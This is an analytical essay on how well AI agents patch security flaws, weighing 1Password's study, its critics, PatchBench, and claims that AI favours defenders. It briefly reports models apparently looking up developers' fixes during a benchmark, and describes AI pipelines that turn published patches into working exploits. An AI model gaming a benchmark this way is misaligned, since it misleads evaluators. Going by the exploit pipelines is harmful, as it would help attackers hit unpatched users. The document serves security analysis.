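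6 flaws × 2 models × 9 prompts × 3 modes × 20 attempts = 6,480 patches

The researchers discarded 400 attempts (6%) in which the model appeared to have looked for the developers' fix. 1Password's own summary, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), gives the results for the remaining 6,080.

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
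| Closed the flaw but changed behaviour it should have kept | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Nearly all of the last group left the original flaw open. According to *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, a Japanese news article on the study (Yamashita, 2026), 51.5% of all patches failed this way. Only 4.5% added a new flaw, and some of those also left the original one open.

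1Password also called more than a third of the successful patches fragile, whether or not they had changed behaviour. The Spring AI flaw let an attacker send text that the program ran as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text before the program evaluated it. As with the patch that strips quotation marks, an attack that doesn't need those characters may still work. A sturdier fix would replace the evaluator with a restricted one that can't run dangerous code.

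Calling these patches "fragile" is partly a prediction, because the graders had accepted them as complete fixes. A working variant exploit for each patch would have confirmed that it was fragile.

### Wrong advice in the prompts

The nine prompts differed in style, detail and accuracy. Some gave a carefully checked account of the flaw and how to fix it. Others gave the wrong cause or recommended the wrong fix.

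In the weekday program, a misleading prompt might say that the list is too short and should have ten entries. An agent that follows this advice makes input 9 harmless, but input 10 still causes a bad read.

The advice greatly affected the share of clean fixes, meaning patches that closed the flaw and kept the program's behaviour. The figures for no guidance and for a plausible wrong fix come from Yamashita, and the others come from 1Password.

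| Information in the prompt | Clean fixes |
|---|---|
| Correct, carefully checked guidance | 31% |
| No guidance on how to fix the flaw | 24.7% |
| Wrong cause or wrong direction for the fix | 15% |
| A plausible but wrong fix | 7.4% |
| All prompts together | 26.0% |

Compared with no guidance, correct advice added about 6 percentage points and a plausible but wrong fix took away about 17. Yamashita writes that agents sometimes followed the wrong instruction even after their own commands had turned up evidence against it. This matters to anyone who pastes a bug report into an agent, since the report's writer may have misdiagnosed the problem.

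The 26.0% average is harder to use because it combines how well a model repairs a flaw with how readily it accepts bad advice, in proportions that depend on which prompts the researchers wrote. For the same models and flaws, the average would have been 31% with only the checked prompts and 15% with only the wrong ones. The 26.0% figure describes actual practice only if developers mislead their agents about as often as 1Password's prompts did.

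Trail of Bits objected to these prompts in its post of 15 September, "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading". Wheeler summarises the complaints in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Some prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix, others prohibited testing, and the researchers left the models' reasoning settings at their defaults instead of choosing the highest.

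The complaint about wrong fixes is fair but explains only a small part of the result. Even with correct guidance, more than two thirds of the patches weren't clean fixes.

The ban on testing could matter more, because an agent that can't run anything can't find out that its patch fails. The 31% figure still reflects this handicap, since it averages all three working modes. The default settings were medium effort for GPT-5.5 and high effort for Claude Opus 4.8, which is reasonable for studying how people use these tools but poor for measuring what the tools can do. No published figure isolates the effect of either constraint.

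PatchBench offers a rough comparison, because it also tested Claude Opus 4.8. The model passed every check on 56.8% of the tasks when it ran in Claude Code and was allowed to compile the program and rerun the PoC. Those flaws were difficult too, but they were all in C and C++, and a fix didn't have to span several files. The gap between that score and 1Password's results probably comes from a mix of harder flaws, tighter constraints and different grading.

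The average is also less precise than the number of patches suggests, because all 6,080 were attempts at only six flaws. The margin of error would be about one percentage point if the patches were independent samples. But 1Password says the clean-fix rate varied considerably between flaws, and each flaw accounts for roughly a sixth of the average. Replacing a flaw that the models fixed 10% of the time with one they fixed 70% of the time would raise the result by about ten points.

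### Models grading their own patches

PatchBench compared the behaviour of running programs, and Team Atlanta's reviewers read every patch. 1Password relied on the two models it was testing to grade the patches. Each model graded its own patches in a fresh session with a different prompt, and also graded the other model's patches. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two grades for each patch because the models differed in how they judged their own work. People reviewed some of the patches, including ones on which the models disagreed.

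The most detailed criticism of this method is Davi Ottenheimer's flyingpenguin blog post, *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*. He cites the paper's own finding that the automatic grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time, and concludes that the graders were wrong one time in three. That may be too harsh if the researchers mostly reviewed disputed patches, which would be harder to grade than the rest. Even so, 65.9% is low agreement for grades on which every headline figure depends.

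We can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the graders were too strict or too lenient. Ottenheimer gives two examples from the paper, and in both the graders were too lenient.

One part of the dispute concerns "Copy Fail", a Linux flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The graders treated the maintainers' fix as the correct answer, but the version they had contained an off-by-one error, a boundary wrong by a single position, which the maintainers corrected in their next change. Of 783 AI patches for this flaw, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught it in only 24.

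The other 224 patches make up 3.7% of those in the study. Counting them would raise the share that introduced a new flaw from 4.5% to about 8%. It would also lower the clean-fix rate by up to 3.7 points, depending on how many the graders had called clean.

The other example is the Chrome flaw, a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Around 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved the mistake into a callback, a function that runs later, instead of removing it. The graders accepted many of these patches as clean fixes.

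Trail of Bits complains about bad advice and a ban on testing, which make the models look worse than they would under good conditions, whereas Ottenheimer's evidence shows lenient grading, which makes them look better. The 26.0% could therefore be too low as an estimate of what the models can do and too high as a count of the clean fixes they wrote in this experiment. Correcting the errors Ottenheimer documents would make the models' record worse, although he treats the errors as proof that the result is false.

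He also objects that the study doesn't compare the models with human developers. This is a serious gap, because a 26% success rate is hard to judge without knowing whether skilled developers would manage 30% or 90% under the same conditions. His own comparison is weaker. He gives humans a clean-fix rate of "zero for two" because the Linux maintainers' first fix had the off-by-one error and the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, shipped a fix that could let a client crash the program. Two faulty fixes aren't enough to estimate how often human fixes fail.

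Other research confirms that official fixes are an imperfect standard for judging AI repairs. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) covers flaws that let people act without permission. It found several defective official patches, including one that failed to block the PoC. For each flaw with a defective official patch, at least one AI-written patch passed both the exploit test and the functional tests.

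### What the 86% counts

Trail of Bits rechecked the patches 1Password released and counted those that blocked the exploit supplied with each flaw. Wheeler reports that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, did so. The count excludes cases where the model seems to have used the developers' fix. Wheeler doesn't explain why 3,067 is only about half of the 6,080 patches 1Password analysed.

This is an exploit-test score and has all the weaknesses of one. An agent that followed the bad advice about the weekday program would count as a success. According to Wheeler, Trail of Bits itself says the figure is far too generous as a measure of repair. The figure is best read as an upper bound, because about 14% of these patches failed even the easiest check and some unknown share of the others were also wrong.

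The 86% and the 26% measure different things, so both could be accurate. The 86% is the share of patches that blocked the supplied exploit. The 26% comes from a different set of patches, and is the share that two language models judged to be complete fixes that kept the program's behaviour. It isn't a lower bound, because the grading was lenient and the true share of clean fixes could be below 26%.

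In PatchBench, about 58% of the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code that blocked the original PoC also passed every other check. If the same proportion held here, the 86% would fall to about 50% under better checks. This is only an illustration, and the true figure may be lower, because 1Password picked flaws with complicated fixes, and a single exploit tests a smaller part of such a fix.

Wheeler handles the dispute sensibly. He reports 1Password's figures, noting that the flaws were complex, then gives the objections and the 86% figure with its limits, and cites PatchBench for "additional figures". He advises against assuming that AI can fix every flaw correctly, though he thinks it can be especially good at small, local fixes once the problem has been identified. He doesn't mention the 65.9% agreement rate, so his readers learn that the prompts may have held the models back but not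 that the graders missed faulty patches.

He also repeats an economic argument from the paper: to judge a patch, reviewers may need to understand the flaw well enough to have written the fix themselves. An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8, including automatic validation. If 26% of patches are clean, each clean one costs roughly $8 to $11 to generate. But a reviewer would have to read about four patches to find it, and that review costs far more. The argument is strongest for complex flaws and for systems that send every patch to a person. Rerunning the exploit and the regression tests before review would eliminate many of the bad patches, though not the false passes.

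### Interests and credibility

1Password had commercial reasons to want attention. It used the study to launch a research unit, Off-by-1 Labs, and it sells a product that gives AI agents access to accounts without revealing the passwords. However, the company does not oppose using AI in security work. *Scaling security reviews at 1Password* (Barker, 2026) describes the company's own AI code reviewer and reports that about two thirds of its security staff's reactions to the tool's findings were negative.

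Trail of Bits had a more direct stake. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. OpenAI made one of the two models in 1Password's paper, which also used two patches from Patch the Planet as a case study in the limits of AI repair. Trail of Bits was therefore defending its own work as well as its partner's.

The two sides also know each other. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, says that all three of the paper's authors came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where she also once worked. She writes that she uses 1Password and wants independent groups to test the AI companies' claims.

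She mainly criticizes the paper's scholarship. The paper claims that very little earlier work exists in its area, but it cites only 19 sources, mostly corporate blog posts, and omits Meta's AutoPatchBench. It calls comments from three people in the industry "peer review." She also found arithmetic errors and a diagram that lacks the asterisks its caption refers to. The asterisks should have marked the steps that AI agents carried out, so without them it is harder to see how much of the study depended on the models.

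None of these faults shows that 26% is wrong, and Hussain doesn't offer another number. She argues that critics can show a claim is unsupported without finding the right answer. That is true, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know how often AI patches work.

Ottenheimer goes much further, calling the study disinformation, announcing that he is filing a complaint and attacking the company over unrelated political matters. But the paper reports its own grading failures and the company released every patch, which is hard to reconcile with an accusation of deceit. He makes a better case that those failures belonged in the abstract and the blog post, where most readers would have seen them. Whatever his motives, anyone can repeat his count of faulty Copy Fail patches with the released data.

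### The revision and the missing word

1Password updated the paper on 26 October. The update changed "Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches" in the title to "LLM-Generated Patches for Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities" but kept the phrase "Often F.L.A.W.E.D." Hoodlet is not an author of the update.

The company's revised summary also has "complex, novel" in its title, and its opening paragraphs give the results for correct and incorrect guidance. The company says it meant the constraints to resemble those developers face, and acknowledges that they may have limited what the tools could produce. It plans to study stronger verification next. The summary still includes the 26.0% figure but omits the 65.9% agreement rate.

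The summary includes advice from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to check patches by running code instead of inspecting it and to keep human experts as the final reviewers. Following this advice would have improved 1Password's grading.

The new titles address a real problem with how the results spread. The study found that most AI patches for six complex flaws failed, which can't support the broader claim in early headlines that most AI patches fail. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* and eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* both leave out the word "complex", although it appears in both articles. CyberScoop did warn that the study hadn't covered newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also reported that 47% of patches succeeded without introducing new problems. The nearest figure in 1Password's results is 46.1%,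 which includes patches that wrongly changed the program's behaviour.

1Password shared the blame with journalists. It announced on its research page that 54% of "AI-generated patches" fail to fix a flaw, add a new one or both, without mentioning complexity or misleading prompts. Ottenheimer notes that the company's original post had "complex" in its first paragraph but not in its title or chart caption.

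People kept repeating the broad version after the criticism. In October, after all three critics had published, Bressers (2026) praised the paper's "very scientific approach" while introducing a podcast interview in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. Yamashita's article, published on 2 December, cites the revised paper under its new title, and its headline says that AI-generated patches are defective three times out of four.

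## From a repair score to the claim that AI favours defenders

The headlines about 1Password's study applied a result on six complex flaws to AI patches in general. Concluding from a repair score that AI favours defenders over attackers is a bigger leap. Attackers have AI tools too, and a fix protects people only if somebody finds the flaw, the project accepts the patch and users install it before an attack.

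Officials and AI companies have made statements that sound like the claim that AI favours defenders, but most are narrower and few rest on repair scores.

### What officials and companies have said

DARPA relies on repair scores the most. Announcing the results of its AIxCC competition in August 2025, DARPA director Stephen Winchell said the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge" in finding and fixing many flaws quickly. The evidence was the competition's totals, plus 11 patches for flaws that nobody had planted. Winchell had just called current methods slow, expensive and dependent on a limited workforce, so he may have meant an edge over those methods as much as over attackers. The competition tested patches more strictly than a plain exploit test does, but it didn't measure what attackers could do with the same tools.

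Anthropic's case rests mainly on bugs found. Its Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from the public. Anthropic writes in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the project helps the most important defenders "gain an asymmetric advantage". By then, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model reported 6,202 flaws it rated serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious.

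That is good evidence that the model finds flaws. Repair lagged far behind: developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. The security expert Schneier complained about this gap, and about Anthropic's refusal to release details, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. Anthropic says it is withholding the details because attackers could use them before patches are widely deployed. This is a normal precaution, but it leaves outsiders unable to check its claims. The company also warns of new risks during a period in which AI finds flaws quickly and people patch them slowly. Its position is roughly that selected defenders gain now and everyone's software gets safer later.

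OpenAI makes part of the objection itself. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced new security tools and argued that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to patching them. "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone," the company writes. But all three benchmarks in the announcement measure attacking skills. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security specialists, scored 85.6% on CyberGym (reproducing known flaws), 39.5% on ExploitGym (turning known flaws into working exploits) and 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether an agent can find flaws and write proofs of concept but doesn't score repairs.

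The closest thing to a repair score in the announcement comes from Codex Security, OpenAI's scanning tool. People had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software had automatically classified over 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI doesn't explain how the software classifies them. If it counts a finding as fixed when a rescan no longer detects the problem, it could count a patch that only hides the flaw from the scanner.

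In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) added that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare". The company bases this on an argument about how fast attackers will adopt AI, exploit tests, and newly found flaws, including over 400 in one operating system's kernel. Bad AI patches would only make this warning about attackers more urgent.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that CodeMender, its repair agent, had 72 security fixes merged into open-source projects in six months. In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced that Google was integrating CodeMender with OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source projects, because more bug reports without fixes mean more work for maintainers. OpenAI reports on its *Daybreak* programme page that maintainers have accepted 458 of 661 patches. Acceptance is better evidence than passing an exploit test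 because somebody who knows the project has agreed to the change, though reviewers can also miss a false pass.

Some defence doesn't involve repair. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes how the company found a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw that has no fix yet) that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

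Weak exploit tests are therefore a problem for any case built on repair scores, and possibly for OpenAI's count of 500,000, but they hardly affect Anthropic's evidence on finding flaws. None of the four organisations argues, in these statements, that AI favours defenders because agents pass exploit tests. But a reader who sees a 97% score might easily make that inference, so it's worth working out how much the score would support it.

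### What happens to 100 flaws

Suppose defenders have found *N* real flaws and an AI agent tries to fix them all. The number closed in time is roughly:

*N* × *f* × *a* × *t*

Here *f* is the share that the agent truly fixes, *a* is the share of its patches that maintainers accept, and *t* is the share of accepted patches that users install before an attack. (Real users don't all update on the same day, so *t* is a simplification.)

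We can use the three PatchBench scores of Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol for *f*. The scores differ because Shen and colleagues checked the patches with different degrees of strictness. For the other two values, we assume, only for illustration, that maintainers accept 80% of the patches and users install 70% of the accepted ones in time.

| What counts as fixed | Calculation | Flaws closed in time |
|---|---|---|
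| The original PoC no longer works | 100 × 0.972 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 54 |
| No tested variant works either | 100 × 0.817 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 46 |
| No tested variant works, and behaviour is intact | 100 × 0.592 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 33 |

So about 54 flaws look closed, 46 resist the tested variants, and 33 do so without breaking anything the checks cover. The same numbers also show where all 100 flaws end up:

| Outcome | Flaws |
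|---|---|
| No patch stopped the PoC | 2.8 |
| Maintainers didn't accept the patch | 19.4 |
| Users didn't install the patch in time | 23.3 |
| Users installed the patch, but a variant still works | 8.7 |
| Users installed the patch, which stops the variants but breaks behaviour | 12.6 |
| Users installed a patch that passes every check | 33.2 |

On these assumptions, slow installation leaves more than twice as many flaws open as false fixes do (23 against 9). The result depends on the invented 70% installation rate, but it's a useful warning against treating patch quality as the whole problem. The number of flaws closed would rise from 46 to 54 if no patch failed a variant, and to 59 if the patches stayed the same but installation rose to 90%.

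The assumed acceptance rate of 80% is a little higher than the 69% in OpenAI's figures. But some of the other 203 patches may still be waiting for a decision, and experts had reviewed the patches before the maintainers saw them. A different acceptance rate would change all three totals in the same proportion, so the top and bottom lines would still differ by a factor of 1.64.

That is true only if maintainers reject good and bad patches equally often, and they should reject bad ones more often. Suppose they still reject a fifth of the patches that stop the PoC, but reject only patches that would fail the stricter checks. They then accept all 59 good patches, and users install about 41 of them in time instead of 33. Careful maintainers can therefore make up part of the difference, but doing so takes up their time.

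The product also leaves out the work of confirming that a finding is real and reporting it to the right people, which has turned out to matter. Five months after Glasswing began, the security firm VulnCheck counted the project's open-source findings and found that only 9.8% had reached a maintainer. If only 10 of the 100 flaws in the example got that far, defenders would appear to close five or six of them in time, instead of 54. The comparison is harsh because VulnCheck's total includes unconfirmed findings, some of which won't be real. Still, a factor of ten at this step would change the result far more than any plausible dispute about *f*.

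### When an inflated score changes the verdict

A badly inflated repair score can still support the right conclusion. Suppose AI lets defenders close *D* flaws in time and lets attackers build working exploits for *A* flaws they couldn't have exploited before. By a crude count, AI favours defenders if *D* is greater than *A*, and their apparent margin is *m* = *D*/*A*.

If the repair test overstates *D* by a factor *k*, the true margin is *m*/*k*. The verdict reverses only if *m* is smaller than *k*.

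In the example, *D* looks like 54. Suppose *A* is 40, also an invented number, so the apparent margin is 1.36. If only patches that resist variants count, *D* is divided by 1.19 and falls to 46, which still leaves defenders ahead. Defenders fall behind if the patches must also keep the program's behaviour, because *D* is then divided by 1.64 and falls to 33. If *A* were 20, defenders would stay ahead on all three counts.

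The smaller correction suits a contest with attackers, as long as developers keep the patches that break features. For a real project, the right figure would probably fall between the two corrected figures, and closer to 33 the more often developers withdraw such patches.

*k* also depends on the system. Across PatchBench's 11 agents, the average correction was 1.26 for security alone and 1.83 for everything. For Meta's early patch generator with Gemini 1.5 Pro, it was more than 11, which would overturn almost any lead.

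No one has measured *m* in a way that fits this formula. Dividing a repair score by an exploit score doesn't give *m*, because the two tests use different flaws and their percentages measure different things. People need a figure for *A* whether they argue that defenders are winning or cite inflated repair scores to argue that attackers are.

The tally is also weak because it counts closed flaws, while an attacker needs open ones. If maintainers accepted every patch and users installed them all at once, the exploit test would suggest that about 3 of the 100 flaws were still open, while the variant tests would show at least 18. The exploit test would overstate the number of fixes by a factor of only 1.19 but understate the number of remaining flaws by a factor of 6.5. With the assumed delays and rejections, 46 flaws would be open according to the exploit test and 54 according to the variant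 tests, and an attacker who needs only one would have many to choose from either way. False fixes therefore matter more as the rest of the chain improves.

### One exploit proves an attack

One successful attack proves that a program can be attacked. If a web page reads a private file from a visitor's computer, no further testing is needed. A fix, however, has to work for every input, and no single test can establish that.

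Passing many tests can make a fix more believable, but confidence grows slowly. Suppose a patch still fails on 1% of the variants that a fuzzer could produce. If the fuzzer draws variants at random, the patch has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row and about a 5% chance of passing 300. PatchBench's directed fuzzing found a median of 33 new variants per flaw. With 95% confidence, passing 33 random tests rules out only failure rates above about 9%.

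Even that is too optimistic. Variants that start from the same PoC tend to resemble one another, so 33 of them provide less evidence than 33 independent tests would. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately rather than at random, and one who reads the patch and works out which path it left unguarded needs only a single input that reaches that path.

This asymmetry makes defenders look stronger than they are when attack and repair benchmarks are compared. Attack benchmarks count a flaw as unexploited when an agent fails to build an exploit, although a better agent or a bigger budget might succeed. Repair scores are too high when a patch passes the benchmark's tests but would fail a better one.

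A developer can avoid the problem by moving the weekday program to a language that checks every list access. No index can then reach memory outside the list, so the developer doesn't have to test 8, 10 and 4,000,000 separately. Google DeepMind says CodeMender does some similar work, rewriting existing code to eliminate whole classes of vulnerability. A mathematical proof that the index always stays between 0 and 6 would also cover every input. Both methods depend on somebody choosing the right property to guarantee, because a program that never reads outside its list can still print the wrong day.

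### What a false fix costs

So far a false fix has counted as zero, the same as no attempt. It can be worse than that, because once the team closes the ticket, users may drop other precautions, such as blocking the vulnerable feature. In the example, this would happen with about nine of the flaws.

Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. They compare the code before and after the change, work out what the new lines prevent, and write an attack that works against anyone who hasn't updated. Security people call such a flaw an n-day, because its fix has been public for some number of days. Turning a patch into an attack used to take considerable skill.

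Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 16 November, describes attackers who have automated the process of turning patches into exploits. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found a program called exploit_agent on an exposed server, connected to several language models. Whenever the makers of popular web applications announced a patch, the program compared the old and new code, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it, with no human involved. Two months earlier, Google had reported that it hadn't seen any fully autonomous attack of this kind.

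The same server held data stolen from victims, along with tools for guessing passwords and planting hidden access on websites, so the data alone doesn't show how many break-ins began with a patch. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it more efficient to use AI to study patched flaws than to search for new ones, since a patch limits how much code they have to study.

Riley also describes how quickly this can happen. Within a day of the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut's print management software, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations and probably used AI-built exploits. But attackers had used both flaws before a fix existed, so the patch wasn't what first exposed them.

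*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes controlled experiments by the research group Epoch AI with GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Mozilla publishes code changes to its Firefox browser before the finished update reaches users, and the model used those changes to attack the current release. For all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

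Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. The researchers had already spent more than $100,000 on earlier experiments and a realistic test environment, so a newcomer couldn't have started for $1,000. The published fixes alone weren't always enough for an attack. To get past the protections in the most recent versions, the model also had to use a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of spending, though Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

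These cases concern users who haven't installed a fix. Neither Riley nor Ament and colleagues describe an attack on an incomplete AI-written patch, but the risk of one is a short inference from their cases. Updating ends the danger if the fix is correct, but a symptom patch like the one in mruby leaves even updated users exposed to anyone who finds the unguarded path, and the published change still points to the flaw. In the example, about 23 flaws have a public patch that users didn't install in time, and around four of those would stay open to a variant even after everyone had updated.

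### What counts in the defenders' favour

Even an incomplete fix can make an attack more work. A criminal with a copied exploit has to write a new one or move on, and many will move on. The Firefox experiments also show how fixing one flaw can stop an attack that needs several. Ament and colleagues expect Mozilla's fix for the second flaw to make future attacks of the same type harder, although it does not address the flaws that the model learned about from published patches.

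How much a symptom patch helps depends on what it costs to find a variant. If a complete browser attack costs $1,000 once the tools are ready, a small change to a known exploit might cost very little, and the patch itself would give attackers a good hint. That is a guess, since these experiments didn't measure the cost of getting around an incomplete fix. A symptom patch also helps more against attackers who reuse other people's work than against a group running something like exploit_agent.

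Defenders can also run stronger checks before releasing a patch than a benchmark that stops at the exploit test. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes pairing the company's models with human experts, who review findings before they reach the maintainers. Defenders usually have the source code, the PoC and the project's tests, and can try to break a patch privately before attackers see the final version.

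This reply is strong but has two limits. First, PatchBench compared each patch with a trusted repaired version, which doesn't exist for a new flaw. Defenders can fuzz the patched program for crashes, but to spot wrong output they need another way to know the correct output, such as the old program's behaviour on harmless inputs. The old program can't show the correct output for an input that had never worked, such as PHP's range(9.9, '0').

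The second is that a check only rejects bad patches. In the example, perfect screening for variants would leave the number of closed flaws at 46. The team would benefit from knowing that the other patches had failed, because it could try again, but the extra work would take time. If that work delayed releases enough to cut timely installation from 70% to 60%, and the second attempts closed no more flaws, the total would fall to 39.

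Attack benchmarks can also overstate what models can do, which may offset some of the inflation in repair scores. Reproducing a known crash, as in CyberGym, falls far short of breaking into a computer. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study of 18 Firefox patches, tested exploits against the browser's JavaScript engine running on its own. This makes results easier to verify but doesn't show that an exploit would get past the rest of the browser's defences. In Epoch AI's experiments, those defences stopped one of the model's early exploits until the model added several more stages.

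If attack tests overstate *A* by a factor *j*, the true margin becomes *m* × *j*/*k*, and the verdict reverses only if *m* is smaller than *k*/*j*. With *j* at 1.25, the attackers' 40 measured exploits would amount to 32 real ones. Defenders, with 46 secure fixes, would then lead by 14 instead of 6.

But attack scores can also be too low. A model may fail because its budget is too small or because it refuses the task. On an internal OpenAI test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5% of the requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, carried out 95.0%. A low attack score for GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore reflect its refusals more than its ability. Ament and colleagues described their task to GLM 5.3 as a security exercise, and it never refused.

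### Early fixes and slow updates

The best argument that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers is that it could keep flaws from reaching users. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to let developers catch bugs before they release software. This removes the last factor from the product, because nobody has to install an update for a flaw that was never shipped. Developers working on their own code also don't have to wait for an outside maintainer. If repair ability stayed the same, 82 of the 100 flaws would then resist the tested variants, compared with 46.

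Anthropic gives some evidence that ownership of the code matters. In three weeks, customers of its Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, far more than open-source developers had patched from Glasswing's reports. The company attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The figure doesn't show how many of the patches would also stop a variant of the original attack.

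The argument applies much less to software that people already run. Old flaws will keep turning up in that software, and each fix has to go through the whole chain while attackers can read it. Early access to a strong model doesn't protect defenders for long either. Ament and colleagues note that exploiting the patch gap used to require expertise or special access to a frontier model, but that by August 2026 a model anyone could download was good enough to exploit it in Firefox.

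They advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, release them faster, and avoid publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but that may be too slow when an exploit takes less than two days to develop. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, whose volunteers normally review changes in public. It may not be enough for closed software, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work from a finished Windows program without the source code.

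Ament and colleagues explicitly decline to say how such models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence. Their experiments measured one attack on two browsers, with no defender responding. Judging that balance would also require knowing how many flaws defenders removed before anyone could exploit them, and how well those fixes held.

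## What is known about AI-written fixes after release

After an AI agent writes a fix, someone has to propose it to the project, the maintainers have to merge and release it, and users have to install the new version. Even then, someone may be able to get around the fix. The AI-written patch for mruby could have gone through all of these steps and still left open the flaw it was meant to fix. Programmes that send AI-written fixes to real projects mostly count how many patches they proposed and how many the maintainers merged.

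### Patch the Planet

Patch the Planet, run by Trail of Bits and OpenAI, publishes some of the most detailed counts. In its first week, in June 2026, its engineers opened 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and filed 51 public issues (bug reports) across 19 projects. Maintainers had merged 37 of the changes by the time Trail of Bits announced the results.

Trail of Bits says those 37 changes include new tests, automatic scanning and features that maintainers had been meaning to add, as well as security fixes. The count leaves out work in private channels and some fixes that the programme prompted but others wrote. For example, after the engineers privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python web library, its maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours.

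A running counter on the Trail of Bits website, covering 72 codebases, has since reached much higher totals:

| Status | Count |
|---|---|
| Issues reported | 2,055 |
| Awaiting a patch | 1,376 |
| Patch written | 679 |
| Patch merged | 472 |
| Patch still open | 207 |

The figure of 472 out of 679, or 70%, shows how much of the queue maintainers have merged, not how often they accept patches. The merged and open patches add up to exactly 679, so patches that maintainers rejected must either drop out of the total or stay under "open". The same is probably true of the 458 out of 661 that OpenAI reported, which looks like an earlier reading of the same counter. Reversions have no category either, so a patch that maintainers merged and later removed may still count as merged.

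The total also needs to be read with care. In a slightly earlier version of the list, Trail of Bits calls the entries "potential bugs" and says they include reports closed during triage. More than a hundred of them concern Scapy, a tool for building and analysing network packets, and many describe much the same failure, in which a malformed packet stops a capture. The entries are therefore less varied than the number of codebases suggests.

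According to OpenAI, Trail of Bits engineers develop the patches to suit each project, so the merged patches are also joint work. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits said the patches "only needed minor tweaks on our side". That is a good result for the programme, but we can't tell from the number of merged patches how often the model's first version was right.

### Other programmes

As of October 2025, Google DeepMind had counted 72 merged fixes from CodeMender. The company said some went into projects of up to 4.5 million lines (The Hacker News, 2025), so the agent wasn't limited to small programs. At the time, Google DeepMind had researchers review every patch before submitting it.

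Kilian and Ingram (2026) describe CodeMender's newer work with OSS-Fuzz in *From Finding to Fixing*. They say that Google tests each patch, has its engineers review it during the beta, and sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code. They don't say how many patches Google has proposed or how many of them maintainers have accepted.

In a small academic study, *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS-Fuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their agent on 45 publicly disclosed flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed, so it had no official fix to remember or look up. The agent produced plausible patches for 33 of them (73.3%). The researchers reviewed the patches by hand and submitted several, and maintainers of four projects had merged five by the time of publication. The researchers didn't submit all 33, so five out of 33 is not an acceptance rate.

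Syzbot, Google's automatic bug-finding service for the Linux kernel, reports around 1,500 findings a year. *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes* (Nogikh, 2026) describes a trial in which an AI agent drafts a fix and sends it to a moderation list, where a reviewer can comment, reject it or approve it. A reviewer who approves a patch signs it by name before it goes to the kernel's public lists. By early August 2026, kernel developers had merged nine of these patches and approved four more. Nogikh doesn't give the number of rejections.

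The largest count comes from Chrome. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that AI now drafts candidate fixes for most of the browser's vulnerabilities, and that versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google doesn't say how many of those fixes contain AI-written code. A change to Chrome's main code typically takes weeks to reach most users. Google moves security fixes into the current release sooner, depending on their severity, and monitors that release for crashes and regressions. Users then have to restart the browser to install the fix, and Google says the delay before they restart can add significantly to the risk of attack. It doesn't say how many fixes it had to withdraw or redo.

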